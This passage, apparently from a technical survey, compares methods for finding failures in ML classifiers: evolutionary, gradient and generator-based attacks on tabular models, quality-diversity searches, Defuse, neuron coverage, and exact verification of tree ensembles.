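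Genetic search didn't outperform random search for every goal. Lower F1 scores generally required more edits, and when Applis and colleagues rewarded the genetic search for making fewer, it behaved much like random search. It also did no better than random when they used mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right name appears nearer the top of the model's list of guesses. The edits that lowered F1 actually improved the mean reciprocal rank from 0.56 to 0.68.

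## Which approach finds more failures, and at what cost?

Applis and colleagues gave their genetic and random searches the same amount of time, but many comparisons run each attack with its own usual settings. One attack may then find more failures simply because it used more computation. Counting each attack's passes through the target model puts the methods on a common scale.

### The cost of one attack

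Let F be the cost of a forward pass through the target model and B the cost of a backward pass. For each starting input, the methods cost roughly

- evolutionary search: children per generation × generations × F
- gradient attack: steps × starting points × (F + B)
- trained generator: T/N + G + F

T is the compute needed to train the generator, N is the number of inputs it then attacks, and G is the compute needed for one pass through it. The last F is the query that checks whether the result fools the target.

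The computation needed for evolutionary search depends on the number of children, because surviving candidates keep their old scores. In its usual setup, MOEVA keeps 200 rows but makes only 100 new ones per generation, so 100 generations take 10,000 queries. CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points, which requires 20 forward and 20 backward passes. If a backward pass takes one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, CAPGD uses the equivalent of 40 to 60 queries, and MOEVA needs about 170 to 250 times as much computation in the target model.

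The difference in running time can be much smaller. A computer can score all the children of one generation together, whereas each gradient step can only start after the previous one finishes. Both attacks also spend time checking rules, and MOEVA has to sort its population.

Evolutionary search doesn't always take this much computation. QuEry Attack, which starts from striped copies of an image, needed a median of 211 queries to fool ResNet-50 on ImageNet. That is about as much computation as 70 to 105 steps of PGD.

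### When a generator pays for itself

Suppose that another attack costs C per input, and that a generator costs c per input once trained. The total costs are equal when

T + N·c = N·C, so N = T / (C − c).

This example uses invented numbers and measures compute in units of one forward pass through the target model. Training a generator on 10,000 rows for 100 rounds, at ten units per row, takes 10 million units, and each attack then takes two. Including training, the generator uses less compute than an evolutionary search at 10,000 units per row after about 1,000 attacked rows, and less than a gradient attack at 60 units per row after about 172,000.

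These figures assume that all the methods succeed equally often. If the generator succeeds on a share s of the rows and the other attack on a share S, the cost per failure is the same when

(T + N·c) / (N·s) = C/S, so N = T / (C·s/S − c).

If the invented success rates are 30% for the generator, 80% for evolutionary search and 60% for the gradient attack, the generator now needs about 2,700 rows to match evolutionary search and 357,000 to match the gradient attack. If the generator's success rate were 2% or less, it would not match the gradient attack at any number of rows.

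Many tables are too small to justify training a generator. The web address data, for example, have only 11,430 rows. A developer could try each row several times, but some of those attempts would repeat the same failure. Debugging also changes the target model, and each new version may require retraining the generator, which adds T to the total again. A generator makes more sense when the model stays fixed and there are very many inputs to test.

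### CAPGD against MOEVA

In the paper that introduced CAPGD, Simonetto and colleagues compared it with MOEVA on 20 combinations of network and dataset, with a straight-line distance limit of 0.5 for both attacks. They started only from rows in the unwanted class that the network had classified correctly. The table gives the network's accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. CAA runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed.

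| Data | Network | Before | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD, MOEVA, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1, 75, 17 |
| Web addresses | RLN | 94.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 1, 74, 19 |
| Web addresses | VIME | 92.5% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 2, 70, 51 |
| Web addresses | STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 2, 90, 73 |
| Web addresses | TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 8, 165, 58 |
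| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5, 124, 83 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1, 50, 10 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1, 49, 13 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 3, 60, 57 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4, 68, 23 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 4, 98, 110 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 9, 98, 112 |
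| CTU | VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 4, 107, 116 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 5, 105, 119 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7, 157, 182 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 3, 65, 49 |
| WiDS | RLN | 77.5% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 3, 52, 49 |
| WiDS | VIME | 72.3% | 51.4% | 59.4% | 50.3% | 2, 48, 41 |
| WiDS | STG | 77.6% | 65.1% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 3, 64, 59 |
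| WiDS | TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5, 77, 25 |

CAPGD did better in ten settings and MOEVA in eight, with two ties. CAPGD's 0.2-point lead on VIME for the web addresses and MOEVA's 0.1-point lead on STG for the loans are too narrow to mean much. The dataset made a big difference, as CAPGD won on all five WiDS networks but on none of the CTU ones.

CAPGD was about 23 times as fast as MOEVA overall. Its times over the 20 settings add up to 73 seconds, compared with 1,696 for MOEVA. The paper doesn't report how many starting rows each time covers, so the time per row can't be calculated.

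CAPGD also uses a repair operator, so the comparison isn't purely between gradients and evolution. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair that follows each step, CAPGD left RLN with 5.3% accuracy on the loan data, so it was a weaker attack than MOEVA, which left 0.8%. Without that repair, CAPGD would have beaten MOEVA on only one loan network, VIME.

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this work, checked nine loan rules separately for the attacks on TabTransformer. CAPGD's rows always satisfied two equality rules that MOEVA's rows satisfied only 31.7% and 8.2% of the time. An effective repair step might therefore help MOEVA too. Testing both attacks with the same repair would show how much the gradient contributes.

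The two versions of the work also disagree about how strong the gradient attacks are. This table shows the accuracy left on the loan data in each version:

| Network | C-PGD: 2023, 2024 | CAPGD: 2023, 2024 | MOEVA: 2023, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 1.9%, 68.3% | 26.5%, 0.2% | 0.6%, 0.8% |
| TabTransformer | 58.4%, 69.5% | 47.7%, 27.1% | 15.0%, 10.7% |
| VIME | 13.7%, 67.0% | 36.9%, 2.6% | 26.9%, 24.1% |

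MOEVA's results barely changed on two of the three networks, but C-PGD, which had nearly eliminated RLN's accuracy in the earlier paper, had no effect on it in the later one. CAPGD became more effective. Its second, random starting point was new in 2024, but that can't explain most of the improvement, since the 2024 version reduced RLN's accuracy to 1.6% even without it. The later paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

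This changes which attack looks better. The two versions share nine combinations of dataset and network. In the 2023 version, MOEVA beat CAPGD on eight of them and tied on the other. In the 2024 version, CAPGD won five, MOEVA won three, and they tied on one. The results therefore depend on the quality of each attack's implementation as well as on the kind of attack.

### Rows that only one attack solves

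Simonetto and colleagues compared which starting rows each attack solved, combining five runs of each attack. CAPGD solved about 6,730 rows, including 477 (about 7%) that neither MOEVA nor a third attack, BF*, solved. MOEVA solved 953 rows that neither of the other two solved.

BF* is a graph search that treats possible rows as points connected by allowed changes, gives each change a weight, and looks for a path with a low total weight to a row the model gets wrong. It was the only attack to solve just five rows. It doesn't account for relations between columns, and it can be extremely slow. On TabNet for WiDS, it took 10,472 seconds (nearly three hours) and lowered accuracy only from 79.7% to 73.1%, but on TabNet for CTU, it lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0%.

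Some of MOEVA's 953 rows come from CTU, where CAPGD solved none. But the two attacks can also find different failures when their overall results are almost identical. For VIME on the web addresses, CAPGD reduced accuracy to 56.3% and MOEVA to 56.5%, while CAA reduced it to 49.5%. Both attacks therefore solved roughly 29% of the rows, and each solved another 7% that the other did not.

CAA takes advantage of this while avoiding unnecessary searches. If CAPGD takes a seconds and solves a share s of the rows, and MOEVA would take b seconds on all of them, CAA should take about

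a + (1 − s)·b.

Running CAPGD first saves time whenever s is larger than a/b. On RLN for the web addresses, a is 1 second and b is 74 seconds, so CAPGD has to solve only 1.4% of the rows to save time, and it solved 87%. The formula predicts 11 seconds for CAA, but the measured time was 19 seconds. MOEVA may take a fixed amount of time to start, or use the 32 processor cores less efficiently when few rows remain.

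The biggest reduction in runtime was on RLN for the loans, where CAA took 10 seconds instead of MOEVA's 50. Over all 20 settings, total runtime fell by only 25%, from 1,696 seconds to 1,266. On CTU, CAA took 8% to 16% longer than MOEVA because CAPGD didn't solve any rows.

CAA also saves less time over MOEVA when a network is harder to fool. In the 2023 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues tested a TabTransformer they had trained on PGD examples from the loan data. CAA took 126 seconds and MOEVA 129, because CAPGD found adversarial examples for few rows and CAA then had to run MOEVA on nearly all the rest.

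### Searching for longer

The main comparison gave MOEVA 100 generations on every dataset. For the CTU data, its designers had used 1,000 in 2021. Simonetto and colleagues later repeated the 2024 test with different numbers of generations, running CAPGD first each time. These are the results for CTU:

| Network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
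| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| TabNet | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

After 100 generations, RLN looked about as robust as TabTransformer and STG. After 1,000, which takes 100,000 queries per row, it misclassified every row. Its accuracy fell by less than two points between 50 and 100 generations, then by 70 points between 100 and 200. A search that seems to have stalled may therefore still succeed if it runs longer. TabTransformer and STG may be more robust, or an even longer search may defeat them too.

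Running CAPGD for longer made much less difference. Increasing its steps from 10 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy under CAA by less than four points in every setting. It had no effect on CTU, so extra gradient steps couldn't have made up for the missing evolutionary search there.

More evolutionary search can give worse results. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA alone and varied the number of generations and the number of children per generation. The first number in each heading is the number of generations.

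| Data and network | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 | 100 × 200 | 200 × 100 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, RLN | 61.2% | 23.6% | 16.2% | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| Web addresses, VIME | 78.5% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| LCLD, RLN | 1.7% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| LCLD, VIME | 28.1% | 26.9% | 30.8% | 31.5% | 33.2% |
| CTU, RLN | 96.4% | 94.0% | 30.3% | 24.1% | 1.0% |
| CTU, VIME | 88.8% | 40.8% | 8.8% | 6.0% | 1.3% |

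On the loan data, increasing MOEVA's queries from 10,000 to 40,000 raised RLN's accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 7.6%. One likely reason is that MOEVA returns only its final population, so it can find an adversarial row and later discard it. Saving every valid adversarial row during the search, as ExpGA does with its discriminatory rows, would prevent this with almost no overhead.

The two middle settings, 100 × 200 and 200 × 100, both use 20,000 queries. Extra generations worked slightly better than extra children on the web addresses and CTU, but slightly worse on the loans. The differences are small, so a developer might prefer more children per generation because a computer can score them in parallel.

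These results are a reason to be careful with other claims of robustness. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 tabular networks, describes its malware networks as completely robust because CAA lowered their accuracy by at most two points in 100 generations. But 100 generations were far too few for RLN on CTU, which has 756 columns, and the malware data has 24,222.

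Limiting computation can also weaken other attacks. *TabAttackBench* (2025) tests attacks on 11 tabular datasets and four kinds of model. One attack, C&W, uses a binary search to balance the size of the change against the model's error. To limit computation, the benchmark allows only ten optimisation steps in each round of that search. C&W typically does worse than the other attacks, perhaps partly because it has so few steps.

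### Generators against evolutionary search

More recent tests don't settle whether gradients or evolution work better on tables. In 2025, Djilani and colleagues tested tabular foundation models with CAA, so their results show how much MOEVA adds to CAPGD, but not how well MOEVA works alone.

There is even less evidence about trained generators. In their 2025 review of 53 papers on tabular attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one, their own 2024 study, that directly compared several kinds of generator. They conclude that most GAN-based attacks still do worse than the best gradient or search attacks. They also found no common benchmark for trained generators, and only four papers that focused on efficiency.

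There still seems to be no comparison of trained generators and evolutionary search at equal total computation, including training. A fair comparison would use the same target model, rules, repair step and distance limit for both, then count the valid failures each finds with a given amount of computation. Using the invented figures from earlier, 10 million units of computation would be enough to run an evolutionary search on 1,000 rows or a gradient attack on about 167,000, but only just enough to train the generator.

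### Rules, tuning and access to gradients

The number of passes doesn't include the work of writing the rules for valid rows, which both CAPGD and MOEVA need. CTU has 360 of these rules. *Tabular Bench* includes a parser that lets people write them as readable formulas, but someone still has to know the rules. After an extensive search, Simonetto and colleagues found only five public datasets that met their requirements, which included real-world data, two classes and known relations between columns.

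Writing rules for CAPGD can take more work than writing them for MOEVA, because each CAPGD rule needs either a useful gradient or a formula for the repair operator.

MOEVA has more settings to tune than CAPGD, including its population size, mutation rate and number of generations. CAPGD's only adjustable setting is the number of steps. Generators may need the most tuning. *Tabular Bench* uses them to create extra training data, not to attack models, and lists the settings tried for each. For WGAN, it lists seven combinations of optimiser and learning rate, each with three batch sizes, so a full search means training 21 generators. A full search for TableGAN means training 27.

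Tuning therefore multiplies T. If the hypothetical generator needed 21 training runs, it would have to attack about 21,000 rows, instead of 1,000, to become more efficient than evolutionary search, and about 3.6 million to become more efficient than the gradient attack. A developer can avoid some tuning by reusing settings that worked on similar data, but the resulting generator may be weaker.

Gradient attacks take extra work when the target is a tree model or a purchased model that can only be queried, because a developer would first have to train a substitute network. In the 2023 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues found that adversarial rows made on one network could fool another on the loan and web address data, even when the two networks were trained on different rows. None of these transferred attacks worked on CTU, so training a substitute there would have added work without finding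 any failures.

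## How much of a model's faulty behaviour does a search cover?

Comparing methods by their cost per failure treats every failure as equally useful. A developer also needs to know how much of the model's faulty behaviour the search has covered, which can mean three things:

- The share of starting inputs that the search can turn into failures. This is the success rate.
- The number of distinct kinds of failure that the search finds, or its behavioural coverage.
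- Completeness, which means that the search always finds a failure if one exists. If a complete search finds nothing, there is nothing to find.

The success rate can mislead. Suppose a developer sorts images of handwritten digits into a grid of 100 cells, using ten levels of stroke thickness and ten levels of slant. Search A and search B start from the same 500 images. Search A turns all 500 into failures, but they are all thin digits leaning left, in four neighbouring cells. Search B produces only 60 failures, but they are spread over 25 cells.

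A's success rate is 100% and B's is 12%, but A's failures average 125 per cell. After looking at a few of them, the developer knows that the classifier struggles with thin, left-leaning digits, and the other 490 or so add very little. B's 60 failures show that the classifier also makes mistakes in at least 21 other cells.

Even so, failures in 25 cells don't necessarily come from 25 separate faults. One cause can affect several neighbouring cells, and the grid can't separate failures that differ in some other way, such as a gap in the stroke. A cell may be empty because the classifier handles those digits well, because the search never tried them, or because no such digit exists. Even if 40 randomly chosen digits from a cell all get the right label, the true failure rate there could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

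### How searches narrow

Genetic algorithms tend to converge because selection fills the population with descendants of a few good candidates. Pareto sorting keeps more variety, but only in the objective values. Suppose MOEVA finds two valid loans that both have a score of 0.45 and a distance of 0.10, one with a longer term and the other with a lower income. A developer would want both, since they suggest different faults. MOEVA treats them as duplicates because their three objective values are identical, and it may drop one when the population is full. It may also keep two loans that differ only in how far the term was extended, because their distances differ.

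A gradient attack follows one path from each starting point, so the variety of its results comes mostly from the starting points. Random restarts add less variety than they seem to, because even widely separated end points, like those Mądry and colleagues found, are all the original image with a little pixel noise. Running a different attack can add more. CAPGD and MOEVA, for example, succeeded on different rows.

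Trained generators can produce any number of outputs, but their training may reward them for repeating a few. If thinning the strokes fools the classifier on most digits, a generator can keep its loss low by thinning the strokes of every digit. GANs are particularly prone to this problem, called mode collapse.

### Keeping the best failure in every cell

Quality-diversity search, also called illumination search, builds the grid into the search itself. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, applied an algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites, to a digit classifier and a simulated self-driving car. For digits it works as follows:

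1. Take 900 test images of the digit 5 and convert each into a set of curves. Choose 800 that are spread widely over the grid.
2. Measure two features of each digit, such as boldness and rotation, and put it in the matching cell. Each cell holds one digit.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly move the control points of its digit's curves.
4. Query the classifier on the new digit and find its cell. Store the digit if the cell is empty, or if it is closer to failure than the digit already there.
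5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the time runs out.

Closeness to failure is the classifier's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a negative value means a wrong answer. A new digit that scores −0.05 replaces one that scores 0.12 in the same cell. The search compares a digit only with others in its own cell, so it keeps a mild failure in an unusual cell however many worse failures it finds elsewhere. Choosing parents at random from the filled cells also stops the search from concentrating on its best results.

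People have to choose the features. Three of the researchers rated 630 digits for boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation, then looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The correlation was 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.67 for boldness, 0.43 for rotation and 0.05 for smoothness, so they dropped smoothness. These maps therefore won't directly show whether the classifier has trouble with sharp corners.

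In an hour, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features, on grids of up to 25 by 25 cells. It did best with rotation and boldness, where it reached over 250 more cells than the next best tool and produced an average of 7,292 failures per run. On the same map, DLFuzz, which changes pixels, produced 111. DeepJanus, an evolutionary search for pairs of similar inputs that the model treats differently, produced 43.

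The comparison favours DeepHyperion because it searches the same map that determines its score. DLFuzz makes only small changes to pixels, so it has little chance of producing a digit with a very different rotation. On the best map for the car, DeepHyperion found an average of 183 failures in 53.4 cells, while DeepJanus found 5.2 failures in 5.1 cells and so almost never repeated a cell. DeepHyperion covered more cells because it found many more failures, although it repeated cells more often.

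Zohdinasab and colleagues also measured how widely the failures were spread. For each failing cell, they counted the steps across the grid to the furthest other failing cell, then averaged these distances. This measure can be misleading by itself. On a 10 × 10 grid, failures in just two opposite corners would score 18, while failures in all 100 cells would score 14.

The maps also show the share of tested inputs that failed in each cell. A cell counts as high-risk if this share is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell where every tested input failed would need at least eight inputs to qualify. The search is designed to keep digits that are close to failing, so these shares don't measure how often the model fails on ordinary handwriting.

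For digits, the high-risk cells suggest faults that a developer could investigate. The classifier often failed on thin digits that leaned left, and it had trouble with bold 5s whose lower part closed into a circle, making them look more like a 6 or a 9. The results for the car are harder to use. The car tended to fail when it drove near the edge of its lane, but failure here means leaving the lane, so this partly describes the failure instead of explaining it. A map based only on the road's shape, using the number of turns and the sharpest turn, had no high-risk region.

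### Aiming at one cell

A developer may already know which cell matters, for example because users have started sending a kind of input that was rare in the training data. For this case, *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) lets the developer specify a range for each feature, then tries to fill that one cell with varied failures.

The search scores each candidate on three objectives: its distance from the target cell, its closeness to failure, and its difference from the results already saved. Distance is the number of cells between the candidate and the target, summed over the features. One version uses a genetic algorithm with distance as its only objective. The version that worked best overall uses Pareto sorting on all three objectives, and measures the difference between two inputs by comparing their compressed codes from a separate neural network. Comparing raw pixels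 or text was less effective.

The tests used the digit classifier and a classifier of film reviews. For reviews, the features were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. The search could replace a word with a synonym, add a synonym after an adjective, or repeat a sentence. The table shows the number of failures from an hour's search, averaged over nine target cells for each kind of data.

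| Data | In or next to the target: DeepAtash | In or next to the target: DeepHyperion | Inside the target: DeepAtash | Inside the target: DeepHyperion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 1.4 |
| Film reviews | 26.8 | 5.8 | 19.5 | 1.7 |

Six of the 18 targets were cells that DeepHyperion had left empty in earlier runs. DeepAtash found failures in all six, averaging between 1.7 and 29.2 per run, so these empty cells were not safe. DeepHyperion found more failures than DeepAtash in only one of the 18 targets.

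Zohdinasab and colleagues deliberately chose cells that DeepHyperion had covered poorly or not at all. This choice suits DeepAtash's purpose but makes its advantage look larger than it would be on typical cells. DeepAtash also uses its whole hour on one cell, so covering a 10 × 10 grid would take 100 hours. It therefore makes more sense to run DeepHyperion first and use DeepAtash for the gaps that matter.

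### Grouping the failures afterwards

Choosing features in advance is difficult when nobody knows what the model gets wrong. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021), a three-stage method for image classifiers, instead collects failures first and then groups them.

The first stage, identification, uses a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE encodes each training image as a code of 10 or 15 numbers. Defuse adds a little random noise to the code several times, decodes the results into new images, and saves those whose predicted label differs from the original image's label. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' search over GAN codes, but Defuse keeps the amount of noise fixed. It also compares predictions with the correct label instead of the classifier's original prediction, so it doesn't miss images that the classifier already got wrong.

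(The published formula for the noise is odd. It draws each number from a Beta distribution with both parameters at 50 or 75, which gives values close to 0.5 and never below zero. Taken literally, this moves every entry of the code up by about half a unit. The software may subtract the average first.)

The second stage, distillation, groups the failures by their codes. Slack and colleagues noticed that failures crowd together in some parts of the code space, which they call misclassification regions. A region is the set of images whose codes lie within a distance r of some centre c, provided that the classifier gets more than a set share ρ of them wrong:

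(number of misclassified images in the region) / (number of images in the region) > ρ.

Defuse finds these regions by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the codes as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. It infers the number of clusters from the data, up to a maximum of 100. Each cluster has a centre and a spread, so Defuse can draw new codes from it and generate any number of similar images.

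In the third stage, correction, a person looks at images generated from each cluster and decides whether they show a real failure. If so, the person gives the whole cluster one correct label. Defuse can start with 50,000 failures, so this replaces tens of thousands of labelling decisions with at most 100. But a cluster might contain two kinds of digit, and one label would then be wrong for some of its images. Slack and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing images only from near each cluster's centre.

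Defuse then trains the classifier further to minimise

L(original training data) + λ·L(labelled failures),

where L is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ sets the weight of the failures. The original data stay in the formula so that the classifier doesn't forget what it already does well. An MNIST classifier scored 98.3% on ordinary test images before the correction and 99.1% after it. For each cluster, Defuse draws 256 images for this training and another 256 to test the result. The test shows whether the correction works throughout a known region, but it says nothing about regions that the search missed.

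The clusters can correspond to recognisable faults. One contained skinny 6s that were classified as 1s. In a traffic sign classifier with 98.7% test accuracy, Defuse found 50 km/h signs misclassified as 80 km/h. Average accuracy understates the importance of fixing that error.

Defuse drops every cluster with a weight below 0.01. With 50,000 failures, this excludes any kind of failure with fewer than about 500 examples. The rule removes meaningless clusters, but it can also remove a rare, serious fault. A developer could rerun the search after each correction, when the common failures should make up a smaller share of the total.

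### Searching for confident errors

All of these searches invent new inputs, whereas the adversarial-distance search of Bennette and colleagues looks for errors on real records. Its score for a record x is

GAD(x) = (average change per column needed to alter the prediction) − F(p),

where p is the classifier's confidence and F(p) is the change typically needed at that confidence, which comes from a curve fitted through all the records. Suppose the typical change at 90% confidence is 0.12. A record that needs only 0.05 scores −0.07, and one that needs 0.15 scores 0.03. The person labels the record with the lower score first, because the classifier seems to be more confident about it than it should be.

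Bennette and colleagues judge the result by the ratio of errors found to errors expected:

(number of errors) / Σ(1 − p).

If a person labels 50 records and the classifier was 90% confident about each, the classifier should have made about five errors. Finding ten errors would give a ratio of 2.

The experiment used three classifiers trained on deliberately biased data, with 100 random samples of 250 test records for each classifier and 50 labelled records from each sample. Adversarial distance had a ratio of about 2 on a dataset of speech sounds. On film sentences, its ratio was close to 1, while every competing search scored below 1. The film classifier wasn't overconfident to begin with, so there was little to find. On yeast proteins, all the searches scored above 1, and adversarial distance scored highest.

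In principle, the method works for any kind of data if an attack exists that can change the prediction. The experiments support this only for numerical data, because even the film sentences were represented as lists of ten numbers. Bennette and colleagues left out categories because they didn't know how the attack should change them.

A high ratio also doesn't imply broad coverage, since the errors could all have the same cause. One earlier search rewarded errors that were spread across the data, to avoid repeatedly sampling one area with many errors. Bennette and colleagues doubt that such a reward matters much in practice, because in previous experiments several searches, with and without it, chose records about as spread out as a random sample. But those results are for all the records the searches selected, and the errors among them may be less varied.

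### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to a neural network. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a threshold, so a set of tests that activates 600 of a network's 1,000 neurons has 60% coverage.

*DeepXplore* (2017) used neuron coverage to guide a search for failures. In three classifiers of handwritten digits, the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, which seemed to leave room for better tests. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron, and reports that unusual behaviour can appear even at 100% coverage. Different networks and thresholds could explain the gap between the figures, which is a reason not to rely much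 on any one percentage.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage helps. They added a term to existing attacks, including PGD, that rewards activating more neurons. In most of their experiments, higher coverage came with fewer failures, less natural inputs and a narrower range of wrong answers. The narrower range is especially bad for debugging, because if nearly every altered digit comes out as an 8, the tests reveal little about how the classifier confuses the other digits.

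One likely reason is that the extra term competes with the attack. A change that activates an inactive neuron uses up some of the allowed distance without necessarily making the model's answer worse. The same neurons can also respond to both a thin 5 that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, so covering them doesn't show that the tests cover both cases.

Other studies support this. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained models on inputs from a coverage-guided tool. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that in these experiments, higher coverage didn't lead to correspondingly better models, and the tool was less effective than PGD. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), earlier coverage-guided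 tools probably found faults because they also searched for adversarial inputs, not because of the coverage.

Researchers have kept proposing and disputing new versions of neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the field, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a criterion that treats each layer separately and accounts for the data distribution. With any measure based on neurons, a developer can't tell from an inactive neuron what kind of input to try next. An empty cell in DeepHyperion's map, by contrast, corresponds to a particular kind of input, such as bold digits that lean right.

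### Proving that no failure exists

None of these searches can show that a model has no failures left, however varied their results. For tree models, an exact method can show that there are no failures within a given distance of a given row. Each split in a tree compares one column with a threshold, so the thresholds divide all possible rows into boxes, and every row in a box gets the same prediction. The exact method relies on these flat steps, which also make gradient attacks fail.

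An invented model predicts default when the outputs of its two trees sum to more than zero. One tree gives −1.5 if the customer is less than two months late and 2 otherwise. The other gives 1 if the latest payment was below 5,000 dollars and −3 otherwise. These two splits divide the possible inputs into four boxes. For a customer who is three months late and last paid 1,000 dollars, the table shows the distance to the nearest row in each box, with months divided by 8 and payments by 50,000.

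| Months late | Payment | Score | Prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Below 5,000 | 3 | Default | 0 |
| 2 or more | 5,000 or more | −1 | No default | 0.08 |
| Below 2 | Below 5,000 | −0.5 | No default | 0.25 |
| Below 2 | 5,000 or more | −4.5 | No default | 0.26 |

The smallest change that alters the prediction is 0.08. If the limit is 0.05, this customer has no adversarial row for a search to find. If the limit is 0.1, the prediction can change, but someone still has to decide whether "default" remains the correct label after the larger payment.

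Real models have far too many boxes to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, therefore rewrite the question as a mixed integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the example, let a be 1 if the customer is less than two months late, and b be 1 if the payment is below 5,000. Each is 0 otherwise. The task is to minimise the squared distance,

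0.0625a + 0.0064(1 − b),

subject to a score of zero or less:

−3.5a + 4b − 1 ≤ 0.

The solution is a = 0 and b = 0, which means raising the payment. Larger models need two more kinds of constraint. One keeps thresholds on the same column consistent, since a payment below 3,000 must also be below 5,000. The other makes each tree use exactly one of its final outputs, the one that agrees with the splits above it. A solver can then discard a whole group of boxes at once if it shows that none of them contains a closer row with a different prediction.

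Rules between columns fit into the same program if they are linear. A one-hot group, for example, needs only a constraint that exactly one entry is 1. The instalment formula for loans doesn't fit directly, because it involves products and powers. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats this method as the strongest possible attacker and notes that the solver can minimise any linear objective. A developer could therefore make changes to some columns count for more than others.

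Kantchelian and colleagues tested models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 images that every model classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of 0.25% or less on ordinary images, but fooling them took smaller changes than fooling any of the other models, by every measure of distance. Part of the gap may come from the search, because the team used an exact method on the trees but gradient descent, which can miss closer failures, on the neural network. However, they also used an exact method on a model built from linear classifiers, and fooling it took larger changes than fooling the trees.

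The random forests that MOEVA attacked looked more robust than the neural networks. For rows where MOEVA failed, the same exact search could show whether the forest had no adversarial row within the limit or MOEVA had missed one, at least where the rules are linear.

The main obstacle is running time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a tree ensemble can ever give a positive score is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle with m conditions on true-or-false variables into a tree ensemble. Each condition becomes a tree that gives 1 if the condition holds and −m if it doesn't. A single broken condition makes the total negative, so the score is positive only if every condition holds. A method that was fast for all tree ensembles would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

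Ordinary models can be much easier to search than the worst case. The solver handled the original model of 1,000 boosted trees, each up to four splits deep. Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a second model on adversarial examples, with 1,000 trees up to six splits deep. The solver hadn't finished after a day on a six-core computer, so they settled for the closest failure it could find in an hour. That shows the model can fail at that distance but doesn't rule out closer failures.

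A developer who only wants to know whether a failure exists within a fixed limit can often stop sooner. The solver keeps a lower bound on the smallest change that causes a failure, and once that bound passes the limit, the row is safe within that limit. The proof covers only that row, so the developer has to repeat the calculation for every other row they want to check.

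## Does an adversarial example show a real fault?

Even an exact solver establishes only that the model's answer changes, not that the new answer is wrong. A reported failure can be spurious in several ways:

- The input is impossible, like a loan whose instalment doesn't match its amount, rate and term.
- An image now belongs to a different class, like a 5 that has closed up into a 6.
- A sentence now has a different meaning.
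- The input is possible and the model gets it wrong, but nothing like it would ever occur in use.

An input can be more or less likely to occur in practice. In their review of tabular attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that slightly raising an applicant's income might not change their credit risk. But the new figure could be inconsistent with their job or declared expenses, and someone checking the application might notice.

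### Rows that could not exist

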